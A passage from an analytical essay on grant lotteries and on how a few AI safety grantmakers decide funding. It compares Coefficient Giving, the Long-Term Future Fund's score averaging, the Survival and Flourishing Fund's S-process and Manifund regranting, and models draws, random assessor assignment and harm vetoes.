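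That trial would test the committee's judgment directly, but sealed scores can do so with fewer grants. If a committee would fund the half of a pool it rates higher, the gap between that half and a random draw is only half the gap between the two halves. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many grants.

Many results that matter are also hard to count. Azoulay and Li note that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute wants its scientists to take risks and accept failures, so a trial that counted their publications would measure the wrong thing. Scientists also start to pursue whatever a funder tracks. One alternative is to have independent experts rate each applicant's best later work without knowing who received a grant. These ratings could still mislead, because a grant may help a scientist publish a discovery just before a rival would have. That would greatly improve her record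 while barely changing the field, which is why Azoulay and Li suggest comparing whole fields as well as individuals.

### Trials under way

RoRI organises the main group of funders running experiments through its AFIRE (Accelerator for Funder Experimentation) project. The project expects each experiment to have a design that can separate cause from effect, a main outcome and analysis plan fixed in advance, and a commitment to publish regardless of the result. RoRI also designs experiments to run at several funders at once. The group's next meeting, on 16 December 2026, is about draws held before peer review.

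In one experiment, AFIRE used 441 submissions to a 2025 conference to test whether language models could match proposals to reviewers. Reviewers who were better matches according to the model tended to consider themselves more suitable. That is useful for running a review, but it doesn't show that those reviewers made better decisions.

The British government's Metascience Unit, set up in 2024, has £49 million for 2026 to 2030, and its work includes large randomised trials of UKRI's funding processes (UKRI, *UK Metascience Unit*). *A year in metascience* (2025) reports the unit's early results, including a trial in which applicants reviewed one another. Decisions came about three months sooner, and the reliability of the average score rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, close to what the formula for averaging reviewers predicts. The unit also ran simulations and trials of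 partial lotteries and judged the evidence too weak to call them a highly effective funding tool. That judgment concerns lotteries as a way to award grants, and they could still be valuable as experiments.

Since 2023, Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) has used a draw for proposals just below the top tier. NERC (2025) compared four rounds with the draw to four earlier rounds without it. Gaps in success rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were all smaller in the later rounds, but chance could explain the reductions, and other things had changed between the two periods. NERC also calculated the effect of other draws on the same proposals. Even a draw among all the proposals reviewers had judged fundable would have done little to close the gaps, so most of the difference arose before the draw, in the applications or in how reviewers judged them.

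None of this shows whether reviewers pick the best research. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 published experiments on working peer-review systems and notes that the experiments don't measure the true quality of the science. Boudreau concludes that review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work.

The British Academy's trial is the most likely to show whether small grants help. Barnett and Clarke, who worked on the New Zealand study, are analysing it. But the trial can't test how well the Fellows could rank the proposals they pass, because they only decide whether each one meets the threshold. The Academy could add that test with little extra work by asking the Fellows to score each proposal as well, without using the scores in the draw.

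## Whose judgment decides AI safety grants now?

A few dozen full-time grantmakers decide where most AI safety money goes. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for about 70 percent of publicly recorded donations for 2025. One of its grantmakers usually investigates a proposal, and senior staff approve it. Smaller funders have averaged several people's scores, or let one enthusiast fund a project that colleagues would turn down. Nobody seems to have measured how often these grantmakers would agree about the same proposals.

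### Where the money comes from

The most complete list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects that applicants post publicly, includes itself in the list. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | General applications? |
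|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Partly |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | No |
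| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not listed | $10M | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1M | $4M | Yes |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its 2025 figure covers 232 public grants, up from 226 in an earlier edition of the list, because Coefficient publishes some grants late. The figure could be too high because it includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, or too low because Coefficient's public database leaves out some large AI grants.

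By these numbers, Coefficient made 72 percent of the listed donations in 2025 and will make 54 percent in 2026. The 2026 share is rougher because the $1 billion is Coefficient's budget for all catastrophic risks and several of the other forecasts are guesses. The smaller totals also include some money for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI at about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million.

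The field is therefore becoming less dependent on one funder, but the funders are less separate than they appear in the table. Moskovitz also provided $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Some people also judge applications at several organizations, so an applicant rejected by one may face the same judge at another. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and now do so for Lightcone Commons, a new platform that advises several donors at once. Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund and used to lead AI grantmaking at Astralis, also evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons.

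A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide, or 70 to 90 if leaders and advisers are included. The estimate was a low-confidence guess made in 20 minutes, and it may already be out of date, because Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grant teams alone. If 60 people direct the $1.85 billion in the table for 2026, each is responsible for about $31 million on average, and if 30 people do, each is responsible for about $62 million.

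### One grantmaker investigates

At Coefficient, a grantmaker investigates a proposal and, if it seems worth funding, writes a recommendation for senior staff to approve. Along the way, the grantmaker can change the proposal a great deal, for example by asking for a bigger budget, a different mix of work, or a second payment that depends on meeting certain goals.

Senior approval restrains a grantmaker who wants to fund something odd, but it does much less to protect an applicant the grantmaker dislikes. If senior staff approve nine in ten recommendations, a grantmaker who decides not to recommend a proposal cuts its chance of funding from 90 percent to zero, an influence of 0.9 on the scale used earlier for review panels. Senior staff also rarely have time to study the subject, so they rely largely on the grantmaker's account of the proposal. The former grantmaker describes arguing for good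 projects inside the organisation as a big part of the job.

The order in which a grantmaker reads proposals matters too. The same person regularly saw proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly, even though the proposals were probably good enough. If a proposal waits until the applicant runs out of money, it has in effect been rejected without anyone judging it.

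### One writes the case and colleagues score it

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, used a more formal method. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes how it worked in 2023. For each application, one fund manager, the principal investigator, assessed the proposal and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at the time and had earlier been between 2.0 and 2.5.

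The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a spin-off with some of the same managers, describes an almost identical procedure in *Our grantmaking process*. It adds that colleagues read the principal investigator's assessment before they score. Their scores are therefore not independent, and a persuasive first assessment can raise or lower all of them.

Averaging scores gives a determined opponent more power than a determined supporter. If one of three managers gives an application −5, it fails even if the other two give it +5, because the average is only 1.7. With four managers, an application with one −5 also fails, because the average can't exceed 2.5. With five, four scores of +5 are enough to outweigh the −5. By contrast, a supporter on a panel of three who gives +5 needs the other two managers to average almost +2.

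When nobody else adds a score, the principal investigator decides alone. Even when others do, the investigator, who assesses the grant first, has a lot of discretion. According to *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), managers chose their own methods for assessing grants and made explicit cost-effectiveness estimates for perhaps 5 to 20 percent of them. The fund also tended to assign similar applications to the same manager, which saves time but means one person's taste can repeatedly affect the same kind of work.

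### One enthusiast can be enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a method called the S-process (for "simulation process"). Its part-time judges, called recommenders, don't vote on each application.

Each recommender instead estimates how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do, how much funding the applicant could receive before another dollar would do no good, and how quickly the value falls in between. The recommenders discuss their differences and revise their estimates. Software then gives each recommender a share of the budget and allocates it in turns of $1,000. Each turn's money goes to the applicant for whom it would do the most good by that recommender's estimates, given what each applicant has already received. Tallinn uses a similar method to decide how much to trust each recommender.

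Suppose three recommenders each control $200,000, and there are two applicants, X and Y. The value of an additional dollar falls steadily as an applicant receives more, reaching zero at $400,000 for X and $800,000 for Y.

| Recommender | Value of X's first dollar | Value of Y's first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6 |
| Second | 0 | 8 |
| Third | 0 | 8 |

The first recommender gives all her money, $200,000, to X, because even after that she values another dollar for X at 5 and another dollar for Y at only 3. Her two colleagues give all their money to Y. So X gets $200,000 even though two of the three recommenders think it is worthless.

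The same opinions can lead to very different grants, depending on how a fund combines them. If the fund had averaged the three sets of numbers and spent the $600,000 accordingly, X would have received about $86,000. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's rule, scores of +5, 0 and 0 would have averaged 1.7, and X would have received nothing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) intends this result, and states that its process generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that everyone likes. This process works somewhat like a golden ticket, except that recommenders have a budget to spread across many projects.

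The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants recommended by twelve people, who worked in three groups called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. Of these grants, 33 were funded by only one track and nine by all three. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, got $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, received $667,000 although its entry carries two asterisks, the fund's mark for public opposition by recommenders.

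These figures slightly exaggerate disagreement, because a track may have given an applicant nothing when another track had already met its needs. But they show how much money a few people can direct. The fund expected the Freedom Track's three members to recommend $2 million to $4 million, and they recommended $14.0 million. In 2026 the fund made the same forecast for that track, which ended up with $31.2 million, about half of the main round.

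The fund has also introduced a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" as a counterweight. It uses the average of everyone's numbers, so it supports projects with broad appeal. It directed 10 percent of the money in 2025 and 16 percent in 2026.

Tallinn has more power over the process than any recommender, because he chooses the panel. A member of an earlier panel reported that Tallinn chose it partly at random. He can also ignore the process's recommendations. In 2023 it recommended $223,000 for a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided to give the group $1 million.

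Other people control who gets into a round and which recommended grants go ahead. About 40 "Speculators" each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, and an applicant who wins one is guaranteed a place in the next round. More than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had such a grant. In 2026, the company that runs the process declined to handle some grants that recommenders supported, after asking nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. Its chief executive later admitted that the year's process had caused confusion and delay.

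### Influence before anyone applies

All three procedures start with a proposal, but a lot of AI safety funding starts with a grantmaker's idea. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides what the field lacks, looks for someone to provide it and helps plan the project. A member of Coefficient's technical AI safety team reported spending most of the working week on active grantmaking, including writing calls for proposals, pitching ideas to researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. Coefficient paused its call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for this work.

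The funders in the table that accept general applications expect to give away about $142 million in 2026, or 8 percent of the total. The amount open to strangers is larger than that, because Coefficient has several public calls and one of its teams takes general applications. Even so, most of the money comes from organisations that find many of their own projects. Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic doesn't reply to most proposals.

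Funders also choose between projects when they write public calls. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to start new AI safety organisations and offers anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The call lists projects Coefficient would like to see. Founders with other ideas can still apply, but many will sensibly propose something on the list.

This kind of influence is hard to detect. Somebody could in principle notice if a grantmaker rejected 20 proposals that use a certain method. But if the grantmaker never mentions the method and leaves it out of every call for proposals, researchers may not apply at all, and the records will show no rejections.

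EA Funds, which launched the Transformative AI Fund to replace the Long-Term Future Fund, argues for open applications. It says a funder who starts with a view of what should exist will find people to build it, but will miss projects that nobody thought to request. The new fund expects many of its best grants to go to such projects, but it started with only about $1 million.

### The case against so much discretion

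An adviser to wealthy donors argued in 2026 that Coefficient's size makes its grantees too dependent on individual employees. One program officer's uncertain judgment can practically decide whether an organisation survives, because often no other funder could replace Coefficient as its main supporter. The adviser has sat in strategy meetings where charities asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. If this is common, grantmakers' tastes also affect work they never see.

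The adviser founded an advisory firm and a fund that would benefit if donors spread their money more widely, and openly discloses this interest. The argument also covers several causes besides AI safety, and it relies on experience rather than a count of how many grantees have one dominant funder. But the basic worry is reasonable, because a funder's mistake may close a charity that gets 80 percent of its income from that funder, but would only inconvenience one that gets 5 percent.

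Another critic, who had built up an AI policy advocacy group, objected in 2025 to the lack of written standards. The critic had helped counties in the western United States award grants for homelessness services, where every application was scored under a published rubric. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. AI safety funders, by contrast, did not make clear to the advocacy group how many meetings with officials or changes to legislation they expected for their money.

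The critic also looked up the careers of grantmakers at five large AI safety funders, and found none who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. By the critic's count, these teams had about four people with academic backgrounds for every one with experience of political advocacy. The critic suspects these grantmakers favour research because they understand it better and know the people who do it.

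This too comes from somebody with a stake in the outcome, and the headcounts depend on how one classifies a career. Still, they show that the grantmakers have similar backgrounds, so their mistakes may not cancel out. They don't show that the teams fund too much research, since people who know a field well may have good reasons to prefer research.

The complaint about rubrics is partly right even for funders that give applications numerical scores. The ARM Fund publishes what it looks for, including a clear account of how the work will reduce risk, a good track record and a low chance of doing harm. It doesn't say how many points each is worth, so two managers could agree on every fact about an application and still give it a 1 and a 4.

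### The case for trusting individuals

Defenders of individual discretion argue that a good grantmaker knows things that a committee doesn't. Someone who has spent months on information security may see at once that a project is excellent, even if the applicant is unknown and the plan would seem obscure to a generalist. Giving everyone's opinion equal weight would lose that knowledge.

Their best evidence is several small early grants. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a summer programme that students were running as a side project. The programme became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers were the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety,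 when other funders doubted the value of popular communication.

These are impressive stories, but the funders chose them after seeing how the projects turned out. We would need to know how many similar grants failed, and how many rejected projects later did well with other money. The former Coefficient grantmaker says some of the successes are confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

Even supporters of discretion disagree about who should have it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the departing head of the Long-Term Future Fund argues that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views, because it leaves too little time for research or running organisations. The fund therefore relied on people who did such work and made grants part-time. The post calls the fund's record "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", which is why the new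 team got a new name.

In a small field, part-time grantmakers are likely to know the applicants. One reader replied to the post that much of the money would probably go to friends and former colleagues. Declaring such ties helps, but a grantmaker who declares a friendship can still overrate the friend's work.

### Spreading power without a draw

The adviser's remedy is to create more large funders, arguing that two organisations of Coefficient's size would be better than one twice as big. An applicant who met a hostile grantmaker at one could try the other.

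The main objection is that a harmful project would also get more chances. If each of five independent funders has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly backing it, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. This is a form of the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the most optimistic of several people decides for everyone. The adviser answers that a few professional funders could discuss applications with each other. That would help stop harmful grants, but the funders would also pick up each other's opinions, so a second application would be judged less independently. New funders may also hire from the same small group of people.

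Regranting spreads power more widely. Manifund gives budgets to experts, who can make grants without anyone else approving the project's merits, and it usually publishes their reasons. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 people, worth $5.1 million. In the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. Eight of the 20 best-funded projects were each backed by only one regrantor, so unusual projects do seem to get funded.

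Each regrantor still has complete discretion over a small budget. The largest grant of that cycle, $200,000 for the research group Forethought, came from a regrantor who had asked the group to apply. Regranting limits the damage from one person's poor judgment by limiting how much money that person controls. The $2.0 million involved is only about half a percent of what Coefficient gave in 2025.

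Lightcone Commons combines the two approaches. It has confirmed 15 evaluators, and donors choose whose advice to follow and how much money to send through each. It also gives some invited people budgets for immediate grants. Because it uses the S-process, it protects applicants from a hostile evaluator better than from an overenthusiastic one.

A written rubric would instead make a grantmaker's reasons easier to check. Fixed points for each criterion would help most with inconsistent scoring, like that of the NIH reviewers described earlier. The critic who wants rubrics would let grantmakers override the total score if they explained why in writing.

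A rubric works best when results are easy to count, like the number of apartments provided, and AI safety funders rarely have such results. If a rubric offers ten points for "likely to reduce catastrophic risk", the grantmaker's taste will determine most of them. Whoever writes the rubric also gains influence over every application. If that person thinks published papers matter more than meetings with legislators, everybody who uses the rubric will favour research.

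Publishing decisions and reasons would let outsiders look for such patterns. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports, with the first due by the end of 2026. By 1 November it had not published any of its grants.

### Do these grantmakers agree with one another?

No published study seems to have compared AI safety grantmakers' separate judgments of the same proposals, so nobody can calculate their reliability the way researchers have for public funders.

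A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund reported in a comment that its managers agreed about the top grants much more often than they disagreed, and usually agreed about the others too. The manager thought this was partly because their judgments were right and partly because the fund had to some extent selected people who reasoned in similar ways. Agreement with grantmakers at other funders was probably lower.

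Experience at the Survival and Flourishing Fund suggests the opposite. A recommender from a round that distributed $9.6 million wrote that any single panel member, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it because there were too few worthwhile projects. The panel came close to spending it all only by combining everyone's favourites. The members must therefore have disagreed about which projects deserved any money.

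Both accounts may be accurate. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers discussed grants with each other and read the first assessor's opinion before scoring, while Tallinn deliberately picked recommenders with different perspectives. We can't infer from either account what would happen if an application went to a different grantmaker at Coefficient, where most of the money is.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders record their numbers before and after their discussions, and each is free to publish their own. The earlier numbers would show how far the recommenders agreed before they had a chance to persuade each other.

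A commenter discussing the Long-Term Future Fund suggested testing directly how much grantmakers agree by picking grants at random and having several grantmakers evaluate them without talking to each other. The test needn't be large. If two grantmakers scored 100 proposals and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63. That would rule out both the low agreement typical of single reviewers at public funders and agreement so close that a second opinion would be pointless. The grantmakers should come from different funders, ideally including some outside effective altruism, because colleagues hired for thinking alike may share the same blind spots.

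## Could AI safety funders use a draw, and at which stage?

AI safety funders could use a draw in small open calls, after a screening stage that no one person controls. It would stop any one grantmaker from picking favourites among the fundable projects. It wouldn't correct the larger choices about which problems to work on and whom to approach. It also wouldn't suit commissioned projects or the grants that organisations need to keep operating. No AI safety funder appears to have awarded grants this way.

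### Has anyone in the field tried it?

People in the field have known about grant lotteries for years. In *Lotteries for everything*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, FJehn (2020) asked whether any of their organisations used draws for research grants, and nobody who replied named one. One respondent had earlier spent about 90 hours reviewing research on random decisions and ended up highly uncertain whether a draw would improve the grants of a funder such as Coefficient Giving. Most of the published models showed only that a draw could beat a particular alternative, often a poor one.

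Avin, who built the simulation of a research field described earlier, told this reviewer that a funder is least likely to improve on a lottery when it doesn't know what other funders will decide, when results take a long time, and when people disagree deeply about how to judge the options. All three conditions are common in AI safety. Avin wrote *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation* while working at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the idea has had an advocate close to the field.

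The closest thing to a draw in AI safety funding is picking judges at random and then letting them choose grants freely. Effective altruists have run donor lotteries for several years, and *Alternatives to donor lotteries* suggests variants, such as one that gives small donors better odds. Jaan Tallinn also reportedly chose one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels partly at random.

*Why We Decided to Pick $2.5 Million of Grants* (Potgeiter and Cooper, 2022) describes a draw for consciousness research grants at the Templeton World Charity Foundation, a private foundation outside AI safety. Reviewers scored 50 proposals without knowing who had written them. Staff discarded those below the median score, gave each of the remaining 27 a random number, and drew the winners from a hat. They had told applicants about the draw in advance. Potgeiter and Cooper thought the changes to the selection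 process seemed effective, but gave no results from the funded research. Their account does show that a private foundation can set up a draw with a simple procedure.

### From priorities to renewal

A grantmaker's taste has its widest effect when a funder chooses its priorities, because a later draw can't help people who work on a subject the funder has decided not to fund. Choosing priorities by draw would be reckless, since some problems matter far more than others, but a funder could use a draw to choose which neglected subjects its staff look into. A former Coefficient grantmaker reports that even a week or so spent on a subject the team had never properly investigated can turn up exciting projects. A funder could list 20 such subjects and draw one for each grantmaker's next free week. The grantmakers would still decide what to fund, but their lack of interest in a subject would no longer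 keep it from being investigated.

When a grantmaker invites proposals personally, a draw can't include people she never thought of, so the funder has to open the call first. Coefficient Giving ran an open call for technical AI safety research in 2025, starting with short expressions of interest. The German and Danish schemes described by the Research on Research Institute hold their draws at that stage. As in those schemes, a draw there would stop a grantmaker from guaranteeing a favourite's success, but she could still reject every proposal of a kind she disliked.

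Screening is harder to randomise than ranking, because somebody has to keep out unsound work. A draw among the proposals that pass screening replaces the ranking, and it limits the influence of one grantmaker's preferences most directly at this stage. That grantmaker could still control which proposals enter the draw, so the funder needs a second person involved in screening.

A grantmaker's taste can also influence how much money each winner gets. Even if she can't choose who wins, she could offer a winner she dislikes a third of the amount requested. The funder should therefore set each budget before the draw.

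A draw can also put larger requests at a disadvantage. The Long-Term Future Fund once published nine fictionalised examples of grants close to its funding bar, totalling $566,000. They ranged from $6,000 for a weekend research project to $175,000 for three years of doctoral work. Suppose a fund has $200,000 and draws projects until it can't afford the next one. The doctoral project can win only if it is drawn first, or second after one of the two cheapest projects. Its chance is about 14 percent, even though the fund has enough money to cover 35 percent of the total requested. Separate draws for small and large requests would fix this.

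At renewal, the funder knows much more because it can look at what the project has done. Choosing by draw would discard that evidence, which is the best the funder has. One reply to FJehn pointed out that a researcher who made an interesting discovery with a random grant might wait years to win another grant to follow it up. If the original grantmaker may have grown too fond of the project, or too tired of it, a different person can judge the renewal.

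### Which grants suit a draw

Small open calls attract many applicants asking for modest sums, and a funder can compare them without having planned the projects itself. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and funded 30 percent of them, making 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, or about $35,000 each on average, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropists set up in 2023, chose one group of projects from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A draw would be practical for an application pool of either size.

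A lottery pool might contain projects like the Long-Term Future Fund's nine examples, which include a benchmark for goal-directed behaviour in language models, a book on international law and AI, and a community-building project in Southeast Asia. The fund had narrowly accepted some grants of this kind and narrowly rejected others. One reader complained that they couldn't tell which of the nine had been accepted. If careful readers can't tell, a draw among such projects would be little worse than a grantmaker's choice.

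In 2023 the same fund was unsure how much money it would have, so it put roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants above its bar on hold. A commenter on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* had spoken to an applicant who didn't know about this. The fund could have used the grants on hold as the pool for a draw, paid the ones selected at once, and told the other applicants their status.

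But if an organisation that depends on one funder had to win a draw with a one-in-three chance every year, its chance of surviving three years would be 1 in 27. Even with a two-in-three chance each year, it would be only about 30 percent. Good staff wouldn't join an organisation with those prospects. Each time a sound organisation lost the draw, the funder would also lose what it had paid to build, such as a trained team.

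Commissioned work doesn't suit a draw because there is no pool of applicants. If a grantmaker asks one group to write a report, she has already used her own judgment to choose who gets the money. The funder could ask several groups to bid and draw among the good bids, but that would turn the commission into a small call for proposals.

A draw is also pointless when there is enough money to fund every good application, as there was in New Zealand in 2016 and 2018. Some AI safety calls may be in this position. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* announced that a new platform was offering $1 million in 2026, in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with three named reviewers. A reply below the announcement gave the impression that there was more money than great applicants, so a draw might be pointless even though the round otherwise looks well suited to one.

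### Drawing lots for the assessor

A funder can also use a draw to decide who assesses each application. This limits a grantmaker's influence over a whole field without leaving any award to chance.

Suppose a fund has six grantmakers and 32 awards to make, and 24 of its 120 applications use the same method. With fair assessors, those 24 would win 6.4 awards on average. But one grantmaker thinks the method is worthless. If the fund gives similar applications to the same person, as the Long-Term Future Fund tended to, and she gets these, all 24 lose. If the fund assigns applications at random, she gets about four of them, and the other 20 win about 5.3 awards if her colleagues treat the method fairly.

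Random assignment helps the method only if the hostile grantmaker would otherwise have judged all its applications. If the fund had given all 24 to someone who admires the method, they might have won more than their share. Random assignment stops the method's funding from depending on one person's opinion. It also helps people who apply again, because the chance of being assigned to the hostile grantmaker both times is only 1 in 36.

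For each applicant, though, the result still depends on luck. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) tells applicants that the outcome of a round "varies based on who reviews it", and that it brings in new recommenders every year. In its 2025 results, the Main Track recommended $1,423,000 for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, while the Freedom Track recommended $77,000. For the research group PIBBSS, the Main Track recommended $12,000 and the Freedom Track $1,002,000. Part of these gaps may arise because one track had already met an applicant's needs, but if the fund had drawn one track to decide alone, both groups' funding would have depended heavily on that draw.

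Random assignment can also waste expertise, for example by giving applications about international law to an information security specialist and the security ones to a lawyer. The fund can reduce this waste by drawing among the two or three people who know each subject. It should first exclude anyone with a close tie to the applicant, although in a small field this also loses expertise. A part-time manager at the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in 2022 that the people with conflicts of interest were often those who knew enough to judge the project well.

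### A round with 120 applications

In a hypothetical round about the size of those calls, a fund receives 120 applications and has money for 32 equal awards. A program officer sorts the applications into three piles.

| Pile | Applications | Awards | Chance of an award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded outright | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Lottery pool | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Rejected | 48 | 0 | 0% |

The draw decides 20 of the 32 awards, or 63 percent, but the officer still decides which applications are rejected, entered in the pool or funded outright. Moving an application from the pool to the rejected pile lowers its chance of an award by 33 percentage points, and moving it from the pool to an outright award raises its chance by 67. She can take any application from no chance to a certain award, so her influence on the scale used earlier is still 1. If she rejects all 24 applications that use a method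 she dislikes, none of them will be funded, just as without a draw.

Now suppose the fund requires two people to agree before it funds or rejects an application outright. Any application they disagree about goes into the pool. The 60 applications that the officer put in the pool will stay there whatever the second assessor thinks, so he reads only the other 60, without knowing which ones she chose to fund and which to reject.

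The result depends on how often the officer and the second assessor agree, which nobody has measured for AI safety grantmakers. If their scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, and the second assessor would sort the applications into piles of the same sizes, they would agree on about four of the officer's 12 favourites and about 29 of her 48 rejections. The other 27 applications would join the pool.

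| | One officer sorts | Two assessors must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Funded outright | 12 | about 4 |
| Lottery pool | 60 | about 87 |
| Rejected | 48 | about 29 |
| Chance in the pool | 33% | 32% |
| Awards decided by the draw | 20 of 32 | about 28 of 32 |
| Largest change one person can make | 100 points | 68 points |
| Awards for the disliked method (6.4 if both are fair) | 0 | about 5 |

The officer can no longer exclude an application that her colleague considers fundable. Her opposition cuts the chance of an application he would fund outright from 100 to 32 percent, and her support raises the chance of one he would reject from zero to 32 percent. Applications using the disliked method now win about five awards, because her colleague rejects only about ten of the 24 and the rest enter the draw.

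This protection would matter to people who criticise their funders. *Doing EA Better*, a 2023 essay on reforming effective altruism, appeared anonymously partly because its writers feared for their future funding. With two assessors, an offended grantmaker couldn't shut a critic out of the draw unless the other assessor agreed.

If the two assessors agreed less, with a correlation of 0.3, the pool would grow to about 93 applications, but each would still have about a 32 percent chance. Shared taste does more harm, because if both assessors dislike the method, all 24 applications lose, as they did with one officer. The second assessor should therefore come from another funder or background, which will be harder to arrange than a draw.

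### The best grants may be worth many times the rest

Many AI safety grantmakers would object that a draw treats an outstanding project like an ordinary one. The part-time manager at the Long-Term Future Fund thought that the top grants were much better than the marginal ones, even when judged in advance. One grantmaker the manager quotes estimated that the best tenth of grants were at least ten times as valuable per dollar as the worst tenth. Another estimated that the top quarter of grants did more than half of the good, which would make the average grant in that quarter at least three times as valuable as the average grant in the rest.

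The fund can answer this by funding the best applications outright. Suppose each of the officer's 12 favourites is worth 10 units and the applications in the pool are worth 1 on average. If she picked 20 from the pool herself, they might average 1.2. Choosing all 32 herself would then yield 144 units, while funding her favourites and drawing the other 20 would yield an expected 140, about 3 percent less. If the fund instead put all 72 applications into a single draw for the 32 awards, it would expect only 80 units.

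These figures assume that the officer is right about the 12. If she is, the two-assessor rule leaves good proposals unfunded, because eight of the 12 drop into the pool and most of those then lose. To save more of them, the fund could ask a third person to read the eight disputed favourites and fund outright any that two of the three support. An enthusiast would then need to persuade only one of the two other assessors.

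Grantmakers' own successes also suggest that the best grants are hard to spot in advance. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, has said that many of its most important grantees didn't look important at first, and his example is the student project that became MATS. That project would probably have lost a draw with a one-in-three chance of winning, but a less sympathetic grantmaker choosing without a draw would certainly have rejected it. Which risk is greater depends on how many grantmakers would have seen the project's promise, which nobody knows.

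The same manager described two kinds of marginal grant. Most have modest value, so further investigation would show only that they were slightly above or below the bar. A draw suits these well. A few are marginal because they might do a lot of good or a lot of harm and the grantmaker can't tell which, so they shouldn't be in a lottery pool.

### Harmful projects and lone optimists

A grant can make AI more dangerous, for example by paying for research that turns out to help people build weapons. A draw that admits every project the assessors disagree about could worsen the unilateralist's curse, because a single supporter can get a dangerous project into the pool.

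Suppose each assessor independently has a 10 percent chance of overlooking the danger and wanting to fund the project outright.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful project wins |
|---|---|
| One officer decides | 10% |
| Two assessors, with disagreements sent to the draw | 7% |
| Either assessor can veto | 1% |
| A veto needs a third person to confirm it | 1.6% |

The 7 percent is the 1 percent chance that both assessors are mistaken, plus the 18 percent chance that exactly one is mistaken multiplied by the 32 percent chance of winning the draw. Two assessors and a draw are therefore a little safer than one officer, but far less safe than a veto. The fund should therefore let people remove harmful projects before the draw. Removing them afterwards would let someone who disliked a winner look for a reason to cancel the award.

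A veto gives a grant officer back some of the power that the draw took away. An officer who dislikes a method could call every application that uses it dangerous. To prevent this, the fund could require her to describe the harm in writing and have a third person confirm it. In the example, this raises the danger only from 1 to 1.6 percent if the third person is as careful as the other two. But none of these rules helps if all three miss the same dangers.

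The ARM Fund already divides the work in a similar way. After its managers approve a grant, other reviewers check matters such as charity law, and nearly all approved grants pass this check. A harm check needs different expertise and has to come earlier.

### Careless and AI-written applications

A draw may attract people who wouldn't have bothered with an ordinary competition. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* lists this among the arguments against lotteries, along with the risk that applicants put in less effort. The problem is more serious now that people can use AI to write a plausible application in very little time.

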